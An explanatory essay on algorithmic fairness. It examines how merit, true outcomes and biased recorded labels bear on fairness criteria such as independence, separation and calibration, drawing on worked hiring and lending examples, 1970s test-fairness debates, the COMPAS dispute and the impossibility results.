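# Should Fair Predictions Follow True Merit? Fairness Criteria, Biased Labels and the Choice of Target Variable

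## What do merit, ground truth and target variable mean?

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical predictions to help decide who gets a loan, a job, release from custody or extra medical care. The field of algorithmic fairness studies when such predictions treat people fairly. Researchers in educational testing proposed fairness criteria similar to today's in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. The current debate gained wide attention in 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk score. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally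 likely to reoffend. Each side of the debate treated a different one of these comparisons as the measure of fairness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

Both comparisons check a score against what people later did. That makes sense only if later conduct is the right standard and the records of it are accurate. Some people doubt that it is the right standard, because they think a fair prediction should sometimes set merit aside, for instance when injustice has shaped it. Others may accept that predictions should follow merit but doubt that the data measure it accurately. These two doubts are easy to confuse, partly because the terms are ambiguous.

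### One hiring decision

Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to help hire bookkeepers. The *inputs*, X, are an applicant's education, years of experience and skills test result, which the firm takes from an application form. The applicant also belongs to a *group*, A, such as a sex or an ethnic group, whether or not the form asks about it. The model turns the inputs into a *score*, R, between 0 and 1. The firm makes a *decision*, Ŷ, by hiring everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t, so Ŷ = 1 if R > t and Ŷ = 0 otherwise. The *predictor* is the rule that turns a person's data into the prediction.

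The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a bad hire hurts the firm as much as missing a good one, the firm should hire anyone who is more likely than not to succeed. *Classification* considers a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. The lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 6/7, about 86%, so it would turn down many people who would probably have repaid.

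The firm wants to know whether the applicant can do the job, which is the *true outcome*, or ground truth, Y*. A year after the hire, a manager rates the new bookkeeper satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the firm stores the rating as the *recorded label*, Y. The next version of the model is trained on many such records, so its *target variable*, the quantity it learns to predict, is the rating. With enough data, the score approaches P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with inputs x whom managers rated satisfactory, which may differ from the share who can do the job.

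In some applications the difference matters little. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), discussing the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, points out that people roughly agree on which emails are spam. They agree much less on who is a good employee, and the choice of definition has consequences. For example, a firm that defines a good employee as a punctual one will tend to rate poorer staff lower if they live further from the office.

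### The gap between merit and the true outcome

*Merit*, in the broad sense, is whatever gives a person a claim to the favourable decision. Philosophers have not settled what that is. Amartya Sen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023), thought that the idea of meritocracy was unclear, though it might have much to recommend it.

In hiring, merit usually means ability, so the better bookkeeper should get the post. But effort can matter too. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, compares two applicants who would serve the employer equally well, one who worked hard all through school and one who skipped classes. One might still think that the first has the better claim. In a hospital programme that offers extra care, patients' claims depend on need, not on what they have achieved. A judge who decides on release before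 trial looks for low risk, and the defendant's talents hardly matter.

*Relative notions of fairness* uses "merit" more narrowly, to mean the qualities that help an institution reach its goals, whatever those goals are. The chapter gives the example of a hypothetical employer who wants to hire people willing to accept a particularly low salary. This employer treats applicants with similar pay demands similarly and could call the result merit-based, though most applicants would not.

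*Desert*, by contrast, is what a person has earned, whether or not it serves the institution. The chapter's example is an applicant who plans to start a family. A prediction that this applicant will take long leave or quit may be accurate, but if they have acquired the same skills as the other applicants, they still deserve the same chance. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) calls the attribute that makes a person deserving the *desert-base*. Contribution, effort and sacrifice are common candidates, but the desert-base need not be something the person did. For example, a customer who unwittingly bought a broken product deserves compensation.

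Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define the *desert decision* as the decision a person deserves based on their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody observes this decision, so they estimate it as a hidden variable. In their loan example, it is the decision a bank would make based on income, debts and past overdue payments, without influence from the applicant's sex or race. Someone must still decide which facts determine what a person deserves.

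### The gap between the true outcome and the recorded label

Even if ability is what matters, the manager's rating may not measure it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, such as teaching skill, and the observable quantity that stands in for it, called a *proxy*. COMPAS, for instance, uses a new arrest within two years as a proxy for reoffending. This proxy misses crimes that led to no arrest and counts arrests of innocent people.

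Jacobs and Wallach use height to explain measurement error. Each reading equals the true height h plus an error. With an ordinary ruler, the errors scatter around zero, so the average of many readings approaches h. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. If one group's errors average b instead of zero, the average of its readings approaches h + b, and taking more readings reduces the scatter in that average without removing b.

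The ruler's errors are random noise. Systematic error in recorded labels is *label bias*, and it often differs between groups, as the dating-site errors do. Noise can do harm too. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a model based on pupils' test scores rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A swing that large is easy to notice, but label bias can stay the same from year to year. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a system that measures "employee quality" by past salary. Salaries are fairly stable, so the system will consistently rate a group that employers have long underpaid as lower quality. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht write in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that "a poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data".

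The two gaps can occur separately. The employer who looks for applicants with low pay demands can record agreed salaries exactly. The label is then accurate but the goal is wrong, so better records would not help the applicants. At an accounting firm with a prejudiced manager, accuracy at bookkeeping is a sensible thing to hire for, but the ratings misreport it, and moral argument about the nature of merit would not help the firm's applicants.

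Much of the technical literature overlooks both gaps. *Classification* says that the target variable "gives us a sense of merit". This is true only if the label matches the true outcome and the true outcome is what gives people their claim. The chapter does later warn that many target variables reflect existing injustice.

### When can anyone observe the true outcome?

Sometimes a test can establish the ground truth. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of a blood test for a disease, assuming the test is flawless. The patient either has the disease now or does not, and the laboratory can test everyone, including the people the model predicted to be healthy.

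Job performance is harder, because it lies in the future and the firm sees it only for the people it hires. Economists and computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if someone observed it and 0 if not. Every rejected applicant gets a zero under this formula, capable or not, so a zero can mean either that a person did badly or that the firm never hired them. The firm can work out how many of its hires did well but not, without further assumptions, how many capable people it turned away.

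In a similar case, Makhlouf and colleagues say that ground truth is available after a few years, once it is known whether a student graduated with high grades. This is true only of the students the college admitted, because the other applicants never receive grades there.

In other datasets, the label records only a human decision, such as "hired" or "admitted", which no later event can confirm or refute. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a system at St George's Hospital Medical School in London that learned from past manual screening. The human screeners had treated spelling and grammar mistakes as signs of poor English and rejected applications that contained them, and non-native speakers made more of those mistakes. The system came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after the English of non-native applicants had improved. Such a system can look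 very accurate when it is measured against the old decisions.

A manager's rating falls between the last two kinds. The employee's work actually happened, but the database contains only the manager's opinion of it.

### Three criteria of fairness

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true. Three fairness criteria dominate the literature, and they have different requirements when base rates differ between groups. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

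*Independence*, also called demographic or statistical parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group (R ⊥ A). For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal acceptance rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The formula does not include the outcome.

*Separation*, or equalized odds, requires R to be independent of A among people with the same outcome (R ⊥ A | Y*). Capable applicants must have the same chance of acceptance across groups, and so must incapable applicants. Much of the criterion's appeal is that it allows groups' overall acceptance rates to differ when their outcomes differ.

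*Calibration within groups* requires that, in every group, a share s of the people with score s turn out positive: P(Y* = 1 | R = s, A = a) = s. If the firm gives 100 women and 100 men a score of 0.7, about 70 of each should be able to do the job. Sufficiency, a slightly weaker condition, requires only that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group (Y* ⊥ A | R), even if that chance is not 70% for a score of 0.7. Scores that satisfy sufficiency can be renumbered to satisfy calibration, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) lists the two conditions under a single heading.

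These formulas use the true outcome Y*, but tests on real data have to use the recorded label Y instead. A predictor can pass the tests with Y and fail them with Y*.

For yes-or-no decisions, separation requires two rates to be equal across groups. The *true positive rate* is the share of truly positive people whom the predictor marks positive, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1). The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative people whom it marks positive, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 0). The denominator of the false positive rate is everyone who lacks the outcome, and sources often get this wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides by everyone *predicted* to have the trait, which gives the false discovery rate instead. *Classification* defines the false positive rate correctly in its main text, but its case study on credit scores mislabels the false negative rate.

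The slip can change a verdict. Makhlouf and colleagues made up a dataset of twelve job applicants, with a label and a prediction for each. Counting through it, and taking the labels as correct, gives these figures:

| | Women (5) | Men (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Acceptance rate | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| True positive rate | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
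| False positive rate | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| False discovery rate | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The false positive rates are equal, although someone using the encyclopedia's wording would report that the women's rate was twice the men's. The predictor still fails separation because it identifies 60% of the qualified men but only a third of the qualified women.

The positive class can also be an undesirable outcome. In hiring, a false positive benefits an applicant who is not qualified. In COMPAS, the positive class is reoffending, so someone who would not have reoffended may be jailed because of a false positive.

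### A thousand places

Suppose an employer has 1,000 places and 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. In group A, 600 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 400 are, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. Being qualified is the true outcome, Y* = 1. There are as many places as qualified applicants, so an employer who could see Y* could accept all of them. The example assumes no particular reason for the difference between the groups, and the employer's records may not show 600 and 400.

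### Two senses of "permitted predictors"

The question of which predictors are permitted depends on what "predictor" means. Computer scientists usually mean a whole prediction rule. A fairness criterion then defines a set of acceptable rules, and the employer looks for the most accurate one in the set. Statisticians often mean a single input, such as age or postcode, so for them the question is which facts about a person a rule may use.

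Deciding which inputs a model may use does not settle which decision rules it may follow, or vice versa. If a firm deletes sex from its application form, its model may still reject capable women more often than capable men. A firm that requires equal error rates will usually need a different threshold for each group, and it can't apply those thresholds without knowing each applicant's group.

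## Why define fairness relative to the true outcome?

The case for judging predictions against the true outcome starts from the principle that a decision-maker should treat like cases alike. Early papers on fair machine learning took this principle indirectly from Aristotle, according to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Every account of algorithmic fairness that compares how people or groups fare relies on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

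The principle of treating like cases alike gives no guidance until someone decides which cases are alike. Defenders of separation answer that cases are alike when they have the same true outcome. In hiring bookkeepers, for example, two applicants are alike if both can do the job or if neither can. Applicants who are alike should have the same chance of being hired whatever their group, which is what separation requires. Groups may still have different acceptance rates, but only to the extent that they contain different shares of capable people.

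### Filling the thousand places

In the earlier example, an employer has 1,000 places, and 600 of group A's 1,000 applicants and 400 of group B's 1,000 are qualified. If the employer could see who was qualified, it would accept exactly those people. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so separation would hold. But independence would fail, because the employer would accept 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

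To satisfy independence and fill every place, the employer has to take 500 people from each group. Even with perfect information, that means rejecting 100 qualified people in A. In B, only 400 applicants are qualified, so the last 100 places go to people who can't do the job. The true positive rates are 83% in A and 100% in B, and the false positive rates are 0% and 17%. A qualified person from A who loses a place to an unqualified person from B has an obvious complaint. Ferrara makes the general point that if one group has better prospects of achieving the outcome, equalizing results may mean preferring members of the other group, which violates equal treatment of individuals.

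Could a cleverer rule satisfy both criteria? Write p for a group's base rate and q for its acceptance rate. The people accepted are some of the qualified and some of the unqualified, so

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If separation holds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

q_A − q_B = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

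When the base rates differ, the acceptance rates can match only if TPR = FPR. A qualified applicant is then no more likely to be accepted than an unqualified one, so the prediction is no better than a lottery at identifying who is qualified. For example, a lottery that gave everyone a 50% chance would hire about 500 people from each group, but only about 500 of the 1,000 hires could do the job.

The same equation makes "only as far as true outcomes differ" precise. TPR − FPR can't exceed 1, so under separation the gap in acceptance rates is never larger than the gap in base rates, and it is smaller when the predictor is imperfect. If the employer's predictor accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups, it fills the places with 560 people from A and 440 from B. The acceptance rates then differ by 12 percentage points, while the base rates differ by 20.

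This clash was already known when Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) graphed it in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and considered what it means for audits. The graph has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. For a fixed acceptance rate q, a group with base rate p can only be at points on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p. The lines for two groups with different base rates cross only at (q, q), which is on the diagonal, where random guessing lies. Any useful predictor is above the diagonal, so if it accepts both groups at the same rate, their error rates will differ.

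In their invented example, a bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. If the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups, the bank preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. It could instead preselect 30% of each group and keep both true positive rates at 70%, but then it would wrongly preselect 10% of the experienced workers who wouldn't repay on time and 26% of the young ones who wouldn't.

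Auditors like independence because they can check it without knowing anybody's true outcome. Bargh and colleagues cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose framework for assessing risk profiling recommends this kind of check and doesn't explicitly mention error rates. An audit of acceptance rates alone can pass a system with very unequal error rates and fail one with equal error rates. Bargh and colleagues therefore want auditors to check whether base rates differ before relying on independence. This is good advice but hard to follow, because an auditor without reliable outcomes has no reliable base rates either.

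### Hardt, Price and Srebro's proposal

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed replacing independence with separation, which they called equalized odds. They raised two objections to independence and credited both to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

One problem with independence is that it doesn't ensure fairness. A firm can hire qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as it hires the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice. If the firm has little training data on a group, its predictor may choose among that group's members more or less at random. Suppose the employer with 1,000 places accepts 500 qualified people from A and 500 random people from B, about 200 of whom are qualified. Independence holds, but a qualified applicant has an 83% chance of being accepted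 in A and a 50% chance in B.

The other objection is that independence rules out the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, whenever base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues think this predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because it represents what actually happened.

The example of the random hires is hard to answer, but it proves only that independence isn't enough, so someone could still demand independence together with a further condition. The perfect-predictor argument would show that independence is unnecessary, but it assumes that the outcome is the right standard and that the data record it correctly. Hardt and colleagues themselves warn, in the shorter conference version of their paper, that measurements of the target variable may be unreliable or biased.

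They also defined a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. It sets no condition for people who would default.

Their method for meeting either criterion adjusts the trained model's output without changing the model. At the time of the decision, it needs only each person's score and group. For equal opportunity, the firm sets a separate threshold for each group so that the same share of qualified people passes. Separation is harder because the true and false positive rates must both match across groups, and moving a group's threshold changes both. As the threshold falls, the two rates rise along a curve called the ROC curve. If the score predicts better for group A, A's curve lies above B's, and the only thresholds that match both rates may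 be those that accept everybody or nobody.

The solution is to randomize some decisions in the group with the better predictions. The firm sets two thresholds for that group. It accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and tosses a weighted coin for those in between.

A simpler case shows how separation can reduce accuracy. Suppose an employer with no fixed number of posts has a yes-or-no predictor that accepts 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in group A, but 70% and 30% in group B. The employer can equalize the rates by ignoring the predictions for a random half of A's applicants and tossing a fair coin for each of them instead. A's rates then become 70% and 30%. If A has 600 qualified and 400 unqualified applicants, the number of qualified people hired from A falls from 540 to 420, the number of unqualified people rises from 40 to 120, and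 nobody in B is better off. Hardt and colleagues accept that separation makes a predictor as inaccurate for everyone as it is for the group it predicts worst. They recommend the adjustment only when better inputs and more data are no longer an option.

Hardt and colleagues also see a benefit in this cost, because it gives the firm a reason to improve its predictions. A lender that only maximizes profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and may therefore refuse the group's creditworthy members. Under equal opportunity, the lender must lower the threshold for a poorly predicted group, so it loses money until it predicts better. This is plausible, but Hardt and colleagues did not test how lenders respond. Separation can also hurt qualified people, such as the 120 in A who lost their posts to a coin toss.

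Their case study used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with people divided into four racial groups. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default, so that a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as a missed good one. They then worked out how much of the maximum profit the lender could keep under each rule:

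| Rule | What must match across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | Score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 92.8% |
| Separation | True and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Independence | Acceptance rate | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under the race-blind rule. Independence reversed this pattern. The order of the rules is more informative than the sizes of the losses. At the threshold that 82% implies, an individual new loan has only about a 2% chance of default. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because it made the difference between their two criteria easier to see.

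Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on what their criterion, separation, can detect. In their numerical example, one lender combines an applicant's financial record with the applicant's group, or with a stand-in for it such as the languages spoken at home. Another lender uses income alone, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Only the first practice looks like profiling, but score, group and outcome have exactly the same joint distribution for both lenders. Any test based on just those three quantities must therefore produce the same result for both, and both violate separation. To satisfy it, the lender that uses income would have to adjust scores by group. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation calls for closer scrutiny but doesn't prove unfairness.

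### The same argument in 1970s testing

Researchers in employment and college testing had made nearly the same proposal more than forty years earlier (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*). The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had put tests under public scrutiny, and researchers tried to define when a test was unfair to a group. They called the true outcome the *criterion*, which in practice was a measurement such as college grades.

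In 1968 T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a group if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for that group's members. Cleary compared admission test scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias against Black students. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can meet this definition of fairness and still exclude far more of one group than that group's actual performance would justify. Thorndike wanted firms to accept applicants from each group in proportion to the share of that group that could succeed.

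Richard Darlington put the competing definitions into one notation the same year. Let ρ stand for a correlation, with A for group, R for test score and Y for the criterion. The definitions differ in how strongly the score may correlate with the group:

- Cleary's allows ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY.
- Thorndike's allows ρ_AR = ρ_AY.
- A third, which corresponds to separation when the variables are normally distributed, allows ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY.
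- The last, a relative of independence, allows no correlation at all.

Suppose group and performance correlate at 0.2, and test and performance at 0.5. The four criteria then permit correlations between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. As the test approaches perfect accuracy, the first three values approach 0.2, while the fourth, which comes from the criterion related to independence, stays at zero. The perfect-predictor argument therefore counts against independence but doesn't help in choosing among the other three criteria.

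Nancy Cole took the remaining step. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a report from 1972 that appeared in a journal the next year, proposed that people who could succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. This is the criterion that Hardt and colleagues later called equal opportunity. In one of Cole's hypothetical cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 31% of the minority and 50% of the majority could succeed, and the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. The share of each group that gets in depends heavily on the definition of fairness:

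| Definition | Minority selected | Majority selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike: in proportion to success | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole: equal chance for those who could succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington: a fixed bonus for minority applicants | 20% | 20% |

In another case, selection by predicted performance admitted no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could have succeeded. Cole thought that applicants shouldn't suffer because an institution had failed to find a good predictor for their group, and that the institution should be responsible for improving it. Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives is much the same. In Cole's examples, the institution lost little by switching to equal opportunity. The largest drop in the success rate of selected applicants was from 88% to 81%.

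Every definition in Darlington's list except the last needs a trustworthy criterion, and testing researchers were already arguing about whether they had one. Thorndike complained that earlier work treated the criterion score as "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". Later, larger studies found that admission tests predicted higher grades for Black students than they later earned. Under Cleary's definition, such a test is biased in their favour. But Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that both the test and the grades may be biased against these students, the grades more strongly.

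Research on definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976, without researchers agreeing on one. By then, several of them had concluded that each definition contained a value judgement that statistics couldn't settle.

### Never favour the less qualified

Separation compares groups, but an applicant who loses a place to someone less qualified has a complaint as an individual. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) address that complaint in *Fairness in Learning*. Under their definition, a decision-maker may give one applicant a higher chance of selection than another only if the first is better qualified. An applicant's merit is the expected reward from choosing them, such as the expected repayment on a loan, rather than the actual outcome. Joseph and colleagues say that their definition doesn't require equal acceptance rates. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016)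 calls this *meritocratic fairness* and shows how to guarantee it without knowing anybody's group.

An employer who already knows everyone's quality loses nothing under this rule, since picking the best applicant satisfies it. Joseph and colleagues studied a lender who is still learning. The lender repeatedly chooses among k groups of applicants and sees the result only for the group it picks. Ordinary learning algorithms try whichever option looks promising. A fair algorithm learns more slowly because it must treat two groups identically until it is nearly certain which is better. In the simplest version of the problem, an ordinary algorithm starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while any fair one needs a number proportional to k³. With ten groups, ignoring constants, that means 10 rounds versus 1,000. For some more complicated problems, the number of rounds a fair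 algorithm needs grows exponentially.

The rule also conflicts with separation when predictions are imperfect. If a firm uses a lower threshold for B to equalize error rates, an applicant from B with a score of 0.55 may get a post over an applicant from A with a score of 0.60. If both scores are accurate estimates of quality, the firm has favoured the less qualified person. Thorndike noticed this in 1971, writing that definitions based on individuals' predicted scores and definitions based on groups' results "will always be in conflict".

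Later authors have used "meritocratic" for different rules. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) uses it for selecting the candidate who ranks highest relative to their own group, even if another candidate is better overall. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses it for making each candidate's chance of selection proportional to merit. If two applicants with merits of 0.6 and 0.4 compete for one post, Joseph and colleagues allow the employer to choose the better one every time, while the proportional rule gives the weaker one a 40% chance.

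### Is the outcome the only relevant likeness?

The widely accepted principle of treating like cases alike doesn't favour separation over independence, because *Fairness as Equal Concession* traces independence back to the same principle. Fleisher argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that deciding which features are relevant takes a moral judgement about what fairness requires, so the principle can't define fairness without circularity. The argument for separation therefore depends on the claim that the true outcome is the relevant feature.

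*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) uses the term *claim differentiator*, or J, for whatever gives some people a stronger claim to a benefit than others, such as need or merit. A rule is fair if people with the same J get the same average benefit in every group. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) shows which fairness criterion follows from each choice of J. The criterion is separation if J is the true outcome and the benefit is the favourable decision, and independence if everyone has an equal claim. If J is some other attribute, such as a professional qualification, then people with that qualification must be accepted at the same rate in every group, regardless of their true outcomes.

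The case for using the true outcome as J is strongest in a criminal trial, where all innocent defendants equally deserve acquittal, whatever else is true of them. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) distinguishes the *moral ground truth*, the fact that justifies treating people differently, from the observed outcome. Guilt is the moral ground truth in a trial, but repayment is a weaker candidate in lending, since a borrower may default because a local factory closed. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) notes that separation is sometimes justified only if people are responsible for their outcomes.

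Egalitarian philosophers go further and hold that people should gain or lose only through certain choices of their own. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* reports that they disagree about whether natural talent is a matter of luck. If it is, being able to do a job doesn't by itself give a person a claim to it, even if injustice played no part in who became able to do it. Employers still have a good reason to hire capable people, because the work needs doing.

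### Must every difference in outcome count?

Separation allows a firm to treat qualified and unqualified people differently, but doesn't require it to. A lottery satisfies both separation and Joseph and colleagues' rule, since nobody has a better chance than a more qualified applicant. So an employer who fills the 1,000 places by drawing lots, and hires about 500 people from each group, violates neither criterion, while one who uses information about merit to reach the same totals violates both. Anyone who thinks the lottery wrongs qualified applicants needs the further premise that merit entitles people to a better chance.

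Treating the outcome as yes or no also hides a choice about what counts as success, and the base rates depend on that choice. The figures in Cole's example fit two bell curves of equal width, half a standard deviation apart, with the pass mark at the majority's average. The minority's success rate is then 0.62 times the majority's. Raising the pass mark by one standard deviation lowers the ratio to 0.42, and lowering it by one raises the ratio to 0.82. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proves that, under the usual assumptions, a suitable pass mark can make any disparity in selection fair by Thorndike's definition. Separation isn't quite so easy to manipulate, because it constrains error rates directly, but the pass mark still determines who counts as qualified. Once it is set, someone who barely passes has the same claim as the best applicant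 in the pool.

Equal opportunity ignores even more. In lending, it assumes that only people who repay have a legitimate claim to a loan, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out, and that a loan is worth the same to each of them. A lender could satisfy it while lending to 20% of the future defaulters in one group and 60% in another. This would hurt the second group more if default ruins people's credit records, but the first group would miss out if even a loan that ends in default helps someone through a bad year. Separation would require the two percentages to be equal, but the lender would still have to find out whether lending to people who can't repay helps or harms them.

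## Is merit what a person goes on to do, or the chance of it?

When a lender decides on a loan, the applicant has neither repaid nor defaulted yet. The ground truth could therefore be whether the applicant later repays, or it could be the applicant's present probability of repaying. Suppose two applicants each have a 90% chance of repaying, and one repays while the other defaults. If merit is the outcome, only the first had a claim to the loan, but if merit is the chance, both had the same claim and the second had bad luck.

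Definitions of fairness differ on this question. Separation compares people who go on to do the same thing, while Joseph and colleagues' rule against favouring the less qualified compares people by their chances of doing it.

The choice between outcome and chance matters less when the fact in question already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts predictions of future events with reports of present facts, such as whether the person holding a phone owns it. A "30% chance" of a present fact reflects only what the observer doesn't know, but whether a person will repay a loan or reoffend may still be undetermined when someone has to decide.

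### Error rates when everyone's chance is known

Imagine a court that knows each defendant's exact chance of reoffending and flags everyone whose chance is above 0.5 as high risk. Groups C and D have 1,000 defendants each. If events match the chances, the results are:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People with a chance of 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| People with a chance of 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
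| True positive rate | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |

Among people who don't reoffend, the court flags members of C more than three times as often as members of D. Yet it never looks at anyone's group, and it treats any two people with the same chance of reoffending identically.

To see why, write r for a person's chance. When a court flags everyone above a threshold, a group's expected false positive rate is roughly

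FPR = (sum of 1 − r over the people it flags) / (sum of 1 − r over the whole group).

The denominator of the false positive rate includes people whose risk is nowhere near the threshold. If 500 people with no chance of reoffending joined group C, its false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the court would treat every original member as before. Error rates therefore depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the court treats people.

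### COMPAS and the impossibility results

The dispute about COMPAS has a similar pattern, except that nobody knows the defendants' true chances. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk. They then searched records from Broward County, Florida, for a new arrest within two years, which is a proxy for reoffending. These were the results:

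| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the last row. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that the error rates took no account of the groups' different base rates. The base rates themselves are doubtful, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

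Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that some gap in error rates was unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate, FNR its false negative rate, and PPV, the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who reoffend. A group of N people contains N(1 − p) × FPR false positives and Np × (1 − FNR) true positives. The ratio of the two is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

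FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that in both groups a tool has a PPV of 60% and misses 40% of reoffenders. If the groups' base rates are 51% and 39%, its false positive rates must be 42% and 26%. In general, if the PPVs match and the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates can't both match. The one exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate.

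Chouldechova also calculated the effect of closing the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS kept the PPV at the white defendants' 59% and lowered the Black false positive rate to the white level, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal PPVs and use a different cutoff for each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who turn out positive, and the same among people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

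The proof is short. Let x be the average score of the people who turn out negative and y the average score of those who turn out positive. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to

p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Separation implies the two conditions on average scores, so it conflicts with calibration in the same cases. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can be approximately met only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

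Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but they don't guarantee it.

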